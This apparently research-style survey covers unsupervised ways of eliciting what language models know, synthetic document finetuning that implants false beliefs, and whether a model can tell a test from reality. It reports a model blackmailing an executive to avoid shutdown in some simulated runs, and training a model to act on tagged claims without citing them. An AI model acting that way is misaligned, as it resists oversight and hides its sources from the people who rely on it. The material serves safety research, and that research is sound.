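Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A readout trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the search recovered only part of the information in the models.

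In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but the search still found the right answer 83.8% of the time. The model seemed to encode some right answers that it didn't give. However, the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's behaviour, so its direct answers may have got worse merely because the prompt was unusual.

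Swapping p(yes) and p(no) in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can't determine which end of its scale means "true". This is the mirror-image problem from truth discovery. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They also suggest a way to choose without one, using statements joined by "and". "London lies on the Thames and cats are mammals" is true only if both parts are, so the correct reading should be the one that rates joined statements true less often than their parts.

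### Other properties that pass the test

Any yes-or-no property of questions can behave consistently under negation, although Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model besides truth would. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A readout with p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q) has a loss of zero. The property could be that most people would answer yes, that the answer is yes in the Holmes stories, or that the question has an even number of letters.

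The search can find only properties that the network represents simply enough, which presumably excludes the number of letters. It could still find popular opinion, since a model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what people are likely to say. Sebastian Farquhar and others raised this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They added a character's opinion to the prompt and found that the search could pick out agreement with the character instead of truth, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

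Burns and colleagues could reply that a readout trained on one set of questions usually worked on others, including quite different tasks, so it had not merely learned a quirk of one set. But a readout that tracked popular opinion would also work across tasks. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this method and a rival one failed to generalise in basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs.

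*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the pairs into groups that share a distracting feature and subtracting each group's own average, so that the feature no longer stands out. This may help when the feature divides the texts into obvious groups, such as those with and without a character's opinion. Popular opinion is harder to remove because it matches the truth on most questions.

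### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization asks for more than agreement between a claim and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a large set of claims and search for a way to label each one true or false so that the labels make sense together. They score a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × [Σ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims)] − (number of contradictions)

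The term in brackets measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If the labels follow one concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, each will be easy to predict. Labels that were all "true" would also be easy to predict, so the last term counts simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

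There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the program starts with about eight claims and labels them at random. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labelled claims, and repairs any contradiction this causes. The program keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, though fewer of these as the search goes on. Keeping some of them helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice.

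Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels they had found. This table compares the results with those from training on external labels and from contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Coherent labels | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a popular misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
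| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The outside labels were the correct answers for every task except the third, where crowd workers supplied them. People who tried the fourth task were right only 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were much more accurate than human judgment on that task.

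Starting the search with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. Unlike contrast-consistent search, this method uses the words "true" and "false", and the model has learned from its training text how people use them. That probably stops the search from settling on labels with true and false swapped.

The method works only if the model already has the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who likes only poems that mention the sun. Given pairs of poems and told only to judge which was better, the model could not guess this preference, and the search did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this failure, in which the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description given everything the pretrained model has learned, much as in minimum description length. The paper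 defends the pretrained model as the best available starting point because it has learned from the largest sample of text, but a good model of text also gives popular errors short descriptions.

### Later tests

Some of the early success had simpler explanations. In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that showing a model a few randomly labeled examples closed 53 to 93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correct examples. Much of the benefit apparently came from seeing what the task looked like. A simple method that fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and removed contradictions between rounds, closed 83 to 100% of the gap.

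They also found that the test on popular misconceptions leaked information from the answer key, because its consistency rule required all the false answers to a question to share one label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all false answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. If the model confidently labels one of them false, the rule makes it label the others false too. The 90.9% in the table therefore overstates how accurate the model is without help from the key.

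Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original method. On the task of choosing the more helpful reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had processed 256 examples. They had confirmed their settings with Wen's team, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone using the method without an answer key would not know when to stop it.

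Canavan and colleagues then tested several methods on harder material, using the feedback method, which takes less compute, in place of internal coherence maximization. When they added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

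The most telling test used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, all but one method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception combined many separate readouts, but such combinations did not reliably solve the problem elsewhere.

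The methods also failed to detect when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and statements of political values, their confidence was about as high for the values as for the maths. These experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might represent accuracy more prominently, but nobody has shown that they do. For now, these methods can easily draw out what a model already represents clearly, but they don't reliably show whether it is true.

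### True, popular, or true in the story

Someone labelling claims by truth would accept that London lies on the Thames, but not that a detective called Holmes lived in Baker Street or that chloroform knocks people out in seconds. Someone labelling them by popular opinion would probably accept the claims about London and chloroform. All three would be true in a thriller in which a kidnapper chloroforms Holmes.

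All three labellings are perfectly consistent, since each gives a claim and its negation opposite labels and marks a joint claim true only when it marks both parts true. A model could also learn to predict any of the three, given enough examples to identify which one was in use. More checks of the same kind would not help, because Russell's novelist could satisfy them too.

Knowing a few correct answers helps only if the rival labellings disagree about them. Canavan and colleagues trained one readout on correct answers about which of two numbers is larger, and it too followed political leaning when they asked about accuracy. Such easy questions can't separate truth from popular opinion, because almost everybody gets them right, or from fiction, because arithmetic is the same in most novels. To tell the three apart, researchers need known correct answers to questions that most people get wrong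 and that have different answers in the stories.

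## Experiments that train a model on consistent false documents

Researchers can create such questions by inventing a false claim. They have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, then train another model on those documents. They then know which of its answers are wrong and where it learned them. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, puts the model in the position of a reader whose sources all agree and are all wrong. Its developers mainly want it for safety tests, for instance to make a model believe that nobody is testing it.

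### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. One such claim is that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Its description includes a discoverer called Dr Elena Marconi, an Oxford institute that analysed 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that profited from the discovery. The descriptions also settle questions that a claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Documents that answered this differently would contradict one another.

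A language model then lists suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. Generating that many costs roughly $80. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each false document, add 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tends to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations.

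They implanted 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already has against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
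| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For comparison, the researchers also tried implanting each claim by stating it persuasively in the instructions before a conversation and, separately, by directly editing the model's stored associations. The direct edits did poorly on nearly everything.

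### What the model does with an implanted claim

The trained models used the claims even when answering questions that didn't mention them. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim recommended them and cited Dr Marconi. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of such degrees, it listed the discovery among the reasons for their growth. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Models that were only given the claim in their instructions did about as well on tests of this kind.

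The two methods produced different results when someone challenged the claim. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. The false documents reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told the trained model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. It still reported the 52–48 result. The model that had only read the claim in its instructions gave the real outcome. In debates with a second model that argued against the claim for four turns, the trained models usually stuck to the claim, while the instructed models often abandoned it.

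Checking a text against what one already accepts would expose many of these claims, but the trained models did this badly. When the researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often found a way to keep both, sometimes by saying vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. A contrary source worked much better than an argument. When a simulated web search returned a full and accurate account, belief in the false claim fell substantially. But when the same search returned a false account to an untrained model that started with the correct belief, that model also moved towards the false claim. The models seem to have deferred to whatever the search returned, so their corrections are not evidence that they could recognise the truth.

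Training did not robustly instil claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. When the researchers showed models the complete true and false accounts side by side, the models seldom chose the false one for claims of this kind.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and prompted it to think critically about possible contradictions. They asked for more steps, more rigour or more simulated time, up to a full working day. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F and considered both temperatures, but settled on the false 450°F. The model switched between the true and false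 claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones.

### What the internal probes found

A standard truth probe is a readout that researchers train on ordinary true and false statements and then apply to new ones. For all but the most egregious claims, these probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false. But they produced much the same results for models that had only read the claim in their instructions, and those models abandoned it under pressure. A probe classifying an implanted claim as true is therefore weak evidence that the model has a settled belief in it.

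Slocum and colleagues also tried a harder test, using a smaller Llama model for convenience. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together and added 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because the probe was trained on other implanted falsehoods, it could use anything that distinguished them from truths. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

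A probe can pick out an implanted claim even if the model believes it. The researchers found signs that one probe responded to truth and falsity, but also to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary the content seemed. The documents may explain the probe's response to ordinariness, because they used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a trained model often named the implanted claim. The documents' wording is the kind of clue Valla looked for, since the author of a real baking manual has no reason to call its oven temperature surprising.

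### What made the documents effective

To find out which features mattered, the researchers began with poor documents. Some contradicted the master description, some supported the claim only vaguely, and some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had a language model revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description or having them state its contents more clearly strengthened belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

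In another test, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other tasks and in reasoning about related things. Paraphrases seem to be enough to teach a model to repeat a claim, but it apparently has to be trained on the claim in many settings to learn what follows from it.

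Models usually began to believe a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well as training on 40,000 different documents. It worked less well for egregious claims. For one egregious claim, the share of false answers was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with many passes over 2,000.

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false claim before training. The researchers measured this by having the model choose between the true and false versions of each claim. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted most of their measures of belief with r² values near 0.6 (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much less predictive.

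A learner that followed Bayes' rule would also rely on its prior probability, unless it mistook the documents for independent reports. Suppose each document favoured the claim by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. If the learner treated 40,000 documents as independent, the combined ratio would be a 173-digit number, enough to overcome almost any prior. If it instead suspected that one author had written everything, it might cap the combined ratio at, say, 1,000. A claim that started at 10% would then reach 99%, while one that started at one in a million would reach only 0.1%. The trained models fall between these two learners, since their priors mattered a great deal but more documents kept increasing their belief in egregious claims. Nothing suggests that the models perform such a calculation, and it may just take more training to overturn something that many other texts support.

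These experiments also give the false documents advantages they would not have in a library. The model is trained on them last, in a concentrated batch, and usually without any text that defends the truth. A hoax of the same size mixed into a model's initial training text might well have less effect.

### Why names and warning labels made so little difference

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to rely on some source tags more than others, which suggests that credible-looking documents should be more persuasive. Slocum and colleagues tested this by revising their finished documents. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The models believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests,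 but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The researchers then labelled the documents as false.

| Change to the training text | Effect on plausible claims | Effect on egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the document is synthetic and false | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| A longer warning that lists the false parts | Little or none | Weaker belief |
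| A notice that it is a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| An instruction to pretend, placed before documents | Weaker belief on the hardest test | No belief |
| An instruction to pretend, placed before conversations | No belief | No belief |

Famous names probably failed to strengthen belief partly because the models already accepted many plausible claims almost completely. But the test that set the true and false accounts side by side was harder to pass, and its results did change with the switch to everyday language, so it could also have detected an effect of changing the names.

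The models seem to have been able to recognise bad documents. When asked directly, they easily found the warnings and judged the documents untrustworthy. Before training on them, the Llama model rated even the documents without warnings as highly synthetic on most subjects, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterwards it rated documents on the implanted subject as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims, such as the Kansas vote, as more realistic than real web pages. The researchers can't tell whether models fail to assess documents during training or assess them and learn the claims anyway.

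A better explanation may be that Krasheninnikov's tags, unlike these labels, predicted whether a text would fit with other text. His model was trained on many definitions that had the bad tag and did not fit other text. The false documents were labelled false, but everything else in the batch on the subject agreed with them, whoever made the claim. Each labelled document therefore helped the model to predict the next, and since training rewards only prediction, they were good sources by that standard. This would also explain why the warnings helped with egregious claims, which conflict with much of what the model had learned before.

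A weak point in this explanation is that naming well-known institutions did not help, even though they presumably have a track record in the original training text. Perhaps their names appear in too many unreliable texts to be a useful clue. One could test the explanation directly by training a model on labelled claims together with plenty of text that refutes them, then checking whether the label protects the model against new claims that carry it.

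Instructing the model to pretend had a different effect. Each training conversation began by telling the model that a set of facts was false and that it must act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction after training, the model no longer endorsed the claims. They suggest that the model had tied what it learned to a role, leaving its ordinary character unaffected. A warning label only marks a claim as false, whereas an instruction to pretend also gives a reason why somebody would assert it. Readers of fiction already understand why an author would write things that aren't true. But novels are documents, and the instruction gave only partial protection when the model was trained on documents.

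The researchers first trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique, synthetic document finetuning, and then gave them the false documents. These models still believed the claims as strongly as the others did. In tests of models from one billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may examine their training text more critically.

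### A tag that the model learns to trust

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe any claim they placed inside a special tag in its instructions, without new training for each one. They collected about 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects and generated up to 500 documents about each, all written as if the claim were true. They then trained the model to predict these documents with the corresponding claim in the tag. They also included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. To test the model, they put new claims in the tag and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the tag as its source.

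On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this at a rate of 0.09. Training on 10,000 claims raised the rate to 0.86, with each tenfold increase in the number of claims adding a roughly equal amount. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

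Here a source tag had a very large effect, which fits the idea that a track record is what matters. Throughout training, the tag's contents predicted the document that followed very well. The model also needed examples of what to do without the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger trained it on documents alone, false claims appeared in its answers even when the tag was missing. They reduced this by adding ordinary questions with the original model's answers, including some with a tag that was empty or contained an irrelevant claim. The labelled documents in the earlier experiment gave the model no comparable training on the same subject with and without the label.

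A model that accepts a tagged claim can invent evidence to defend it. One version read a tagged claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, it made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the conflict.

The tagged claims were still held less firmly than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the original model held to it less than 1% of the time and the tag-trained model 47%. Models trained on a single claim held to it more often than either. The method may also work less well in larger models. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the tagged claims, but did so without citing the tag at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag openly.

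### Losing track of what exists

Learning one false claim can also make a model more credulous about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by asking the model whether named things were real or fictional, a test they credit to Peter Nutter and others. The score is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation. One set of fictional names came from famous stories. The other contained newly invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, each paired with a real thing of the same kind.

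| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average probability that a new invention is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The models' confidence that real things were real did not change, but they more often treated names they had never seen as real. Thousands of confident documents about a made-up event may have taught them that confidently named things usually exist. The effect was weaker for Hogwarts, presumably because so much text identifies it as fictional. The tag-trained model's scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so such tests would not have revealed the problem.

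For a text-only learner, a weaker sense of what exists is more worrying than a single false belief, such as a wrong oven temperature for baking, because it affects how the learner reads later texts.

### Belief or role-play?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether these models were only pretending by comparing them with a model told to pretend a claim was true. Both gave the false answer to ordinary questions. The researchers then created situations in which a false answer would do harm, which gave a model that was only pretending a reason to stop. The pretending model often dropped the claim. The trained models were much more likely than the pretending model to keep it when it was a subtle falsehood or a false report of an event before the end of their original training text. This is probably the best evidence that training can do more than make a model pretend.

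The case that the model believes the tagged claims is weaker. Sutradhar and Roger used a second stage of training that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model not to mention the tag without making it believe the claim any more than before.

Some of the answers they counted also look like role-play. In one case, the tag contained a claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015, and a questioner asked how many years passed between Facebook's founding and that invention, "based on this account". The model mentioned that phrase in its reasoning and answered 11. A reader could answer a question about a novel's plot in the same way, without believing the story.

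They therefore used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the model's internal state partway through a calculation into the words that state points towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". Just after reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, against 0.013 for the tag-trained model, which was about the same as for true claims. But the training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.33, so the low count inside the tag may partly reflect a generally weaker response to false statements. In the model without the second stage of training, the count also did not predict which claims the model would defend against a sceptical user.

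Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a model holds a belief they tried to implant, because checking for it requires the same tests as checking for any other belief. In one test, they told a model in the middle of a fictional scenario that it could stop role-playing. Google's Gemini nearly always dropped its character and said what it was. But when its instructions stated plainly that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They cite this as part of their evidence that a prompt can change a model's beliefs, and they suspect that the effect depends on how plausible the prompt is. Plausibility was also the most important factor for implanted claims.

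They also explain why a model's behavior reveals little about its beliefs. An observer who knows that a dog is hungry can watch where it goes and infer where it believes the food is. With a language model, the observer is usually unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation the model only produces more text. Sutradhar and Roger met this difficulty when they gave the larger model control of an email account in a fictional company. In some runs it blackmailed an executive who was about to shut it down. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with a tagged claim that the company was real and in 13 of 120 without the claim, which is not a clear difference. The model may not have believed the claim, or it may have believed it and had no reason to act differently. The researchers do not claim that it believed such facts about its own situation.

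## When the author's world is not the learner's

The emails in that blackmail test described a company that existed only inside the test. Even if they had all agreed with one another, a model that believed them would have been wrong about where it was. Most of the checks described so far test whether authors are sincere and competent, but do much less to test the shared-world assumption, which is that the authors' world is also the learner's.

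### Old books, chosen books and books from elsewhere

The assumption fails most simply when the world changes after somebody writes about it. A learner with dated street directories, from 1892 and several other years, can measure how fast the entries go out of date. If 3% of shops close or move each year, an entry has about a 74% chance of still being right after ten years and a 40% chance after thirty. Claims about rivers stay true for longer, and the learner can estimate a separate rate for each kind of claim. But it can't work out today's date from its books, except that today is no earlier than the date of the newest one.

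A learner has more trouble if somebody has chosen its books. Suppose a librarian removes every report of a railway accident. The remaining books are honest and accurate, but a learner that argues from silence, as Valla did about the missing coins, will conclude that Victorian trains never crashed. It can protect itself only by allowing for the possibility that reports were removed. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody would have removed them, the lack of reports can favour "no accidents" by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.05, or 20, however many books it reads.

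Someone may also write the books specifically for the learner, as researchers did with the false documents about Fibonacci numbers in financial markets. Strictly speaking, this breaks the first link, because the writer doesn't believe the documents. But they read as if sincere people wrote them in a world where Dr Marconi made her discovery, so the learner still has to determine whether that world is its own.

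The hardest case arises when nobody has censored or forged the books, but they describe a world other than the reader's. Imagine a reader that exists only inside a computer simulation of a small island, and whose operators give it a library from their own world. The encyclopedist correctly believed that London lies on the Thames, but there may be no London in the simulation. The books would contain exactly the same sentences if the reader had lived in the authors' world.

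### Why no check inside the library can decide

Call the whole library C. Let S be the hypothesis that the learner lives in the authors' world, and D the hypothesis that it lives in a different one. Bayes' rule gives:

P(S | C) / P(D | C) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(C | S) / P(C | D)]

If the reader's location affected neither what the authors wrote nor which books the reader received, then P(C | S) = P(C | D). The last ratio is 1, so reading the books does not change the odds.

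Checking the books more carefully doesn't help, because counting contradictions, scoring sources and listing shared errors are all calculations on C, and a learner that has already taken the whole of C into account gains nothing from them. One book may seem to favour S, but if the whole library is equally probable under both hypotheses, the other books must exactly cancel that evidence. Truth discovery had the same problem on a smaller scale, when a set of answers and its mirror image fit the text equally well.

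The argument requires the two probabilities to be equal or very nearly equal. If each page were only 1.001 times as probable in a shared world, and the pages were independent, 10,000 pages would give a likelihood ratio of about 22,000.

When they are equal, the cost can be large. An incidental detail in a novel had about a 0.86 chance of being true, on the assumption that the novelist and the learner share a world. Suppose the learner gives that assumption a probability of only 0.5, and that a detail like this would be true 10% of the time in some other world. The estimate becomes:

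0.86 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.48

Reading more novels can't fix this, because even certainty about the novelist's world would raise the learner's confidence about its own world only to 0.55.

| Probability that the worlds match | Detail from one novel | Detail that is certain in the author's world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

These errors also come all at once. With 1,000 such details and a match probability of 0.5, either about 860 are true or about 100 are, though the average is about 480. Checking even one detail against its own world would therefore help the learner a great deal. If that detail were correct, the odds of a shared world would rise from even to 8.6 to 1, a probability of about 90%, and a second correct detail would raise it to nearly 99%. A text-only learner can never make such a check, but a chatbot with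 a search tool or a camera might, provided that nobody has staged what it sees.

### Does a simpler hypothesis deserve more belief?

When evidence can't separate two hypotheses, a learner can still prefer the simpler one. One precise way to do this, which uses the same idea as minimum description length, is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to state it. Stating the island story means describing the authors' world and then adding a computer, an island and operators who hand out books. If the addition takes 20 bits, the story starts out about a million times less probable than the plain one.

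This usefully lets the learner believe that London lies on the Thames. But the number of bits depends on the language the descriptions are written in, and nothing guarantees that the learner's world is simple. The learner may have read that simple theories have done well in physics, but that is a fact about the authors' world. Simplicity also doesn't always favour the ordinary explanation. "One program wrote all of these documents" is a short hypothesis, and it was true of the 40,000 documents about Fibonacci prices.

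For a language model, some versions of the different-world hypothesis are also ordinary. Developers build many artificial test environments, and models' training data includes descriptions of them. If one conversation in 50 is a test, a model should start with a 2% probability that it is in one, however many bits it takes to describe the test. Simplicity is a reasonable answer to the island example, but a poor one here because the probability depends on how often tests happen.

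### Does constructed text give itself away?

A fabricated library may contain signs of how somebody made it. If so, the two hypotheses don't give the text the same probability, and the equal-likelihood argument doesn't apply. The false documents in earlier experiments used too many expressions of surprise, and a model rated them as highly synthetic before it trained on them.

People who make such documents can remove many of these signs. For each false claim in their collection, Sutradhar and Roger had a model write documents of 18 types in six styles, from encyclopedic to casual, and at three lengths. Some documents stated the claim outright, while others mentioned it only in passing or took it for granted. An editing pass then removed placeholders, hedging, comments about the text itself and any allusion to the truth. A program then discarded documents containing words that would have shown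 they were synthetic.

This kind of cleaning also leaves a trace. Under the instructions, none of the hundreds of documents about a claim could contain hedging or a rival account, whereas real writing on most subjects includes some doubt and disagreement. A learner could treat the missing disagreement as a sign of bias, like the unanimous witnesses at a biased line-up. The makers could invent a few doubters, but each such improvement takes work, and a larger library takes more. So traces give the learner some protection against forgers who are careless or short of money.

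Signs that a text was constructed don't help the reader on the island, whose books are genuine, and they don't show that a text is false, since a program can write an accurate textbook. To spot these signs, the learner also has to know what genuine text looks like, which it can learn only from the text it has. A learner whose whole library came from one program would have nothing to compare it with.

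### Which river does the learner's word name?

Another reply accepts that the learner may live in a different world but denies that this makes its beliefs false. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain which had always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences, could not be right in thinking "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" has never had any connection with real vats. At most, the word refers to something in the computer's program.

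Chalmers (2003) used the same fable in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, written for the website of the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulation without knowing it. He argues that someone who had always lived in such a simulation would be right about most everyday things. Tables would really exist, although they would ultimately consist of computation. On this view, "I am in a matrix" is a claim about what the physical world is made of and does not imply that the world is an illusion.

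That still leaves room for large mistakes. *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties*, a blog post on Chalmers's argument, points out that the person's mind would exist outside physical space and time while acting on a body inside them. A materialist in the matrix would therefore be wrong about minds, even while being right about tables. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Kant Meets Cyberpunk* uses virtual worlds to argue only that the fundamental nature of things might be beyond the reach of the physical sciences.

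The island reader doesn't see or touch the things its words name, as people in the matrix do, and its words came from outside. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) discuss a case closer to its own in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They draw on externalism, the view in philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. They argue that even if a language model receives only strings of text, the natural histories of those strings may be enough to connect the model's words with the world. The word "Thames" in an encyclopedia goes back through earlier books to people who stood on the river bank.

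If they are right, the island reader's belief that London lies on the Thames is true, because it is about the authors' river. The reader has learned a great deal about a real place without living there, much as historians learn about Rome. This gain doesn't depend on any prior.

But it doesn't tell the reader whether there is a river on its island. Words such as "here" and "now" get their reference from the situation of whoever uses them, whatever their history. The estimate of 0.48 still applies to any question about the learner's own surroundings. A word's history can also lead back to an invention. "Sherlock Holmes" leads back to Conan Doyle, and "Dr Elena Marconi" to a researcher's instructions to a program. The learner can't tell from the name alone where its history ends.

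Putnam's argument applies only to a brain that has always been in a vat. Someone whose brain was put in a vat last night still means ordinary trees by "tree", and is mistaken about seeing one. A language model that learned from real people's writing and is then tested is more like that person. It can have false beliefs about its surroundings, including the belief that they are fake.

### True news judged false

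In November 2025, Google released a language model called Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Its initial training text ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it replied that they were fake. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his complaint that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

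Gemini 3 sometimes got the date wrong even when its instructions stated it correctly. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, which appeared two days after the release, describes what happened when the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI asked the model to edit it. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning treated this date as being in the future and the rival model GPT-5 as not real, and the model edited the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". In another chat, its reasoning denied that Gemini 3 existed.

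Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found the same habit in a version that could search the web. In its reasoning, the model called true news reports from 2026 satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the vice president hosting a radio show, it decided the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and somebody was testing it, and it took the date in its instructions as further evidence. The post says the model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a reader who saw only the answers would seldom have noticed the habit.

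These are informal reports about one model, and none of them tests an explanation. A likely explanation is that the model had learned a rule from its training text, where anything that described late 2025 as the present had to be a forecast, a story or a misprint. Treating such writing as invented would always have been right. The rule failed once late 2025 arrived and people began writing about it as the present. This is the simplest way the shared-world assumption can fail.

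The model's response to Karpathy's evidence also follows the equal-likelihood argument. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to the year being 2025, and thinks that a prankster could fake any article. The articles are then about as probable under a prank as in a real 2025, so even a thousand of them leave the probability at about 5%. A search that the user can't control is better evidence. If its results are 100 times more probable in a real 2025, the probability rises to 84%. But someone who can stage a whole test can also stage the search results, which is what the model seemed to suspect in February.

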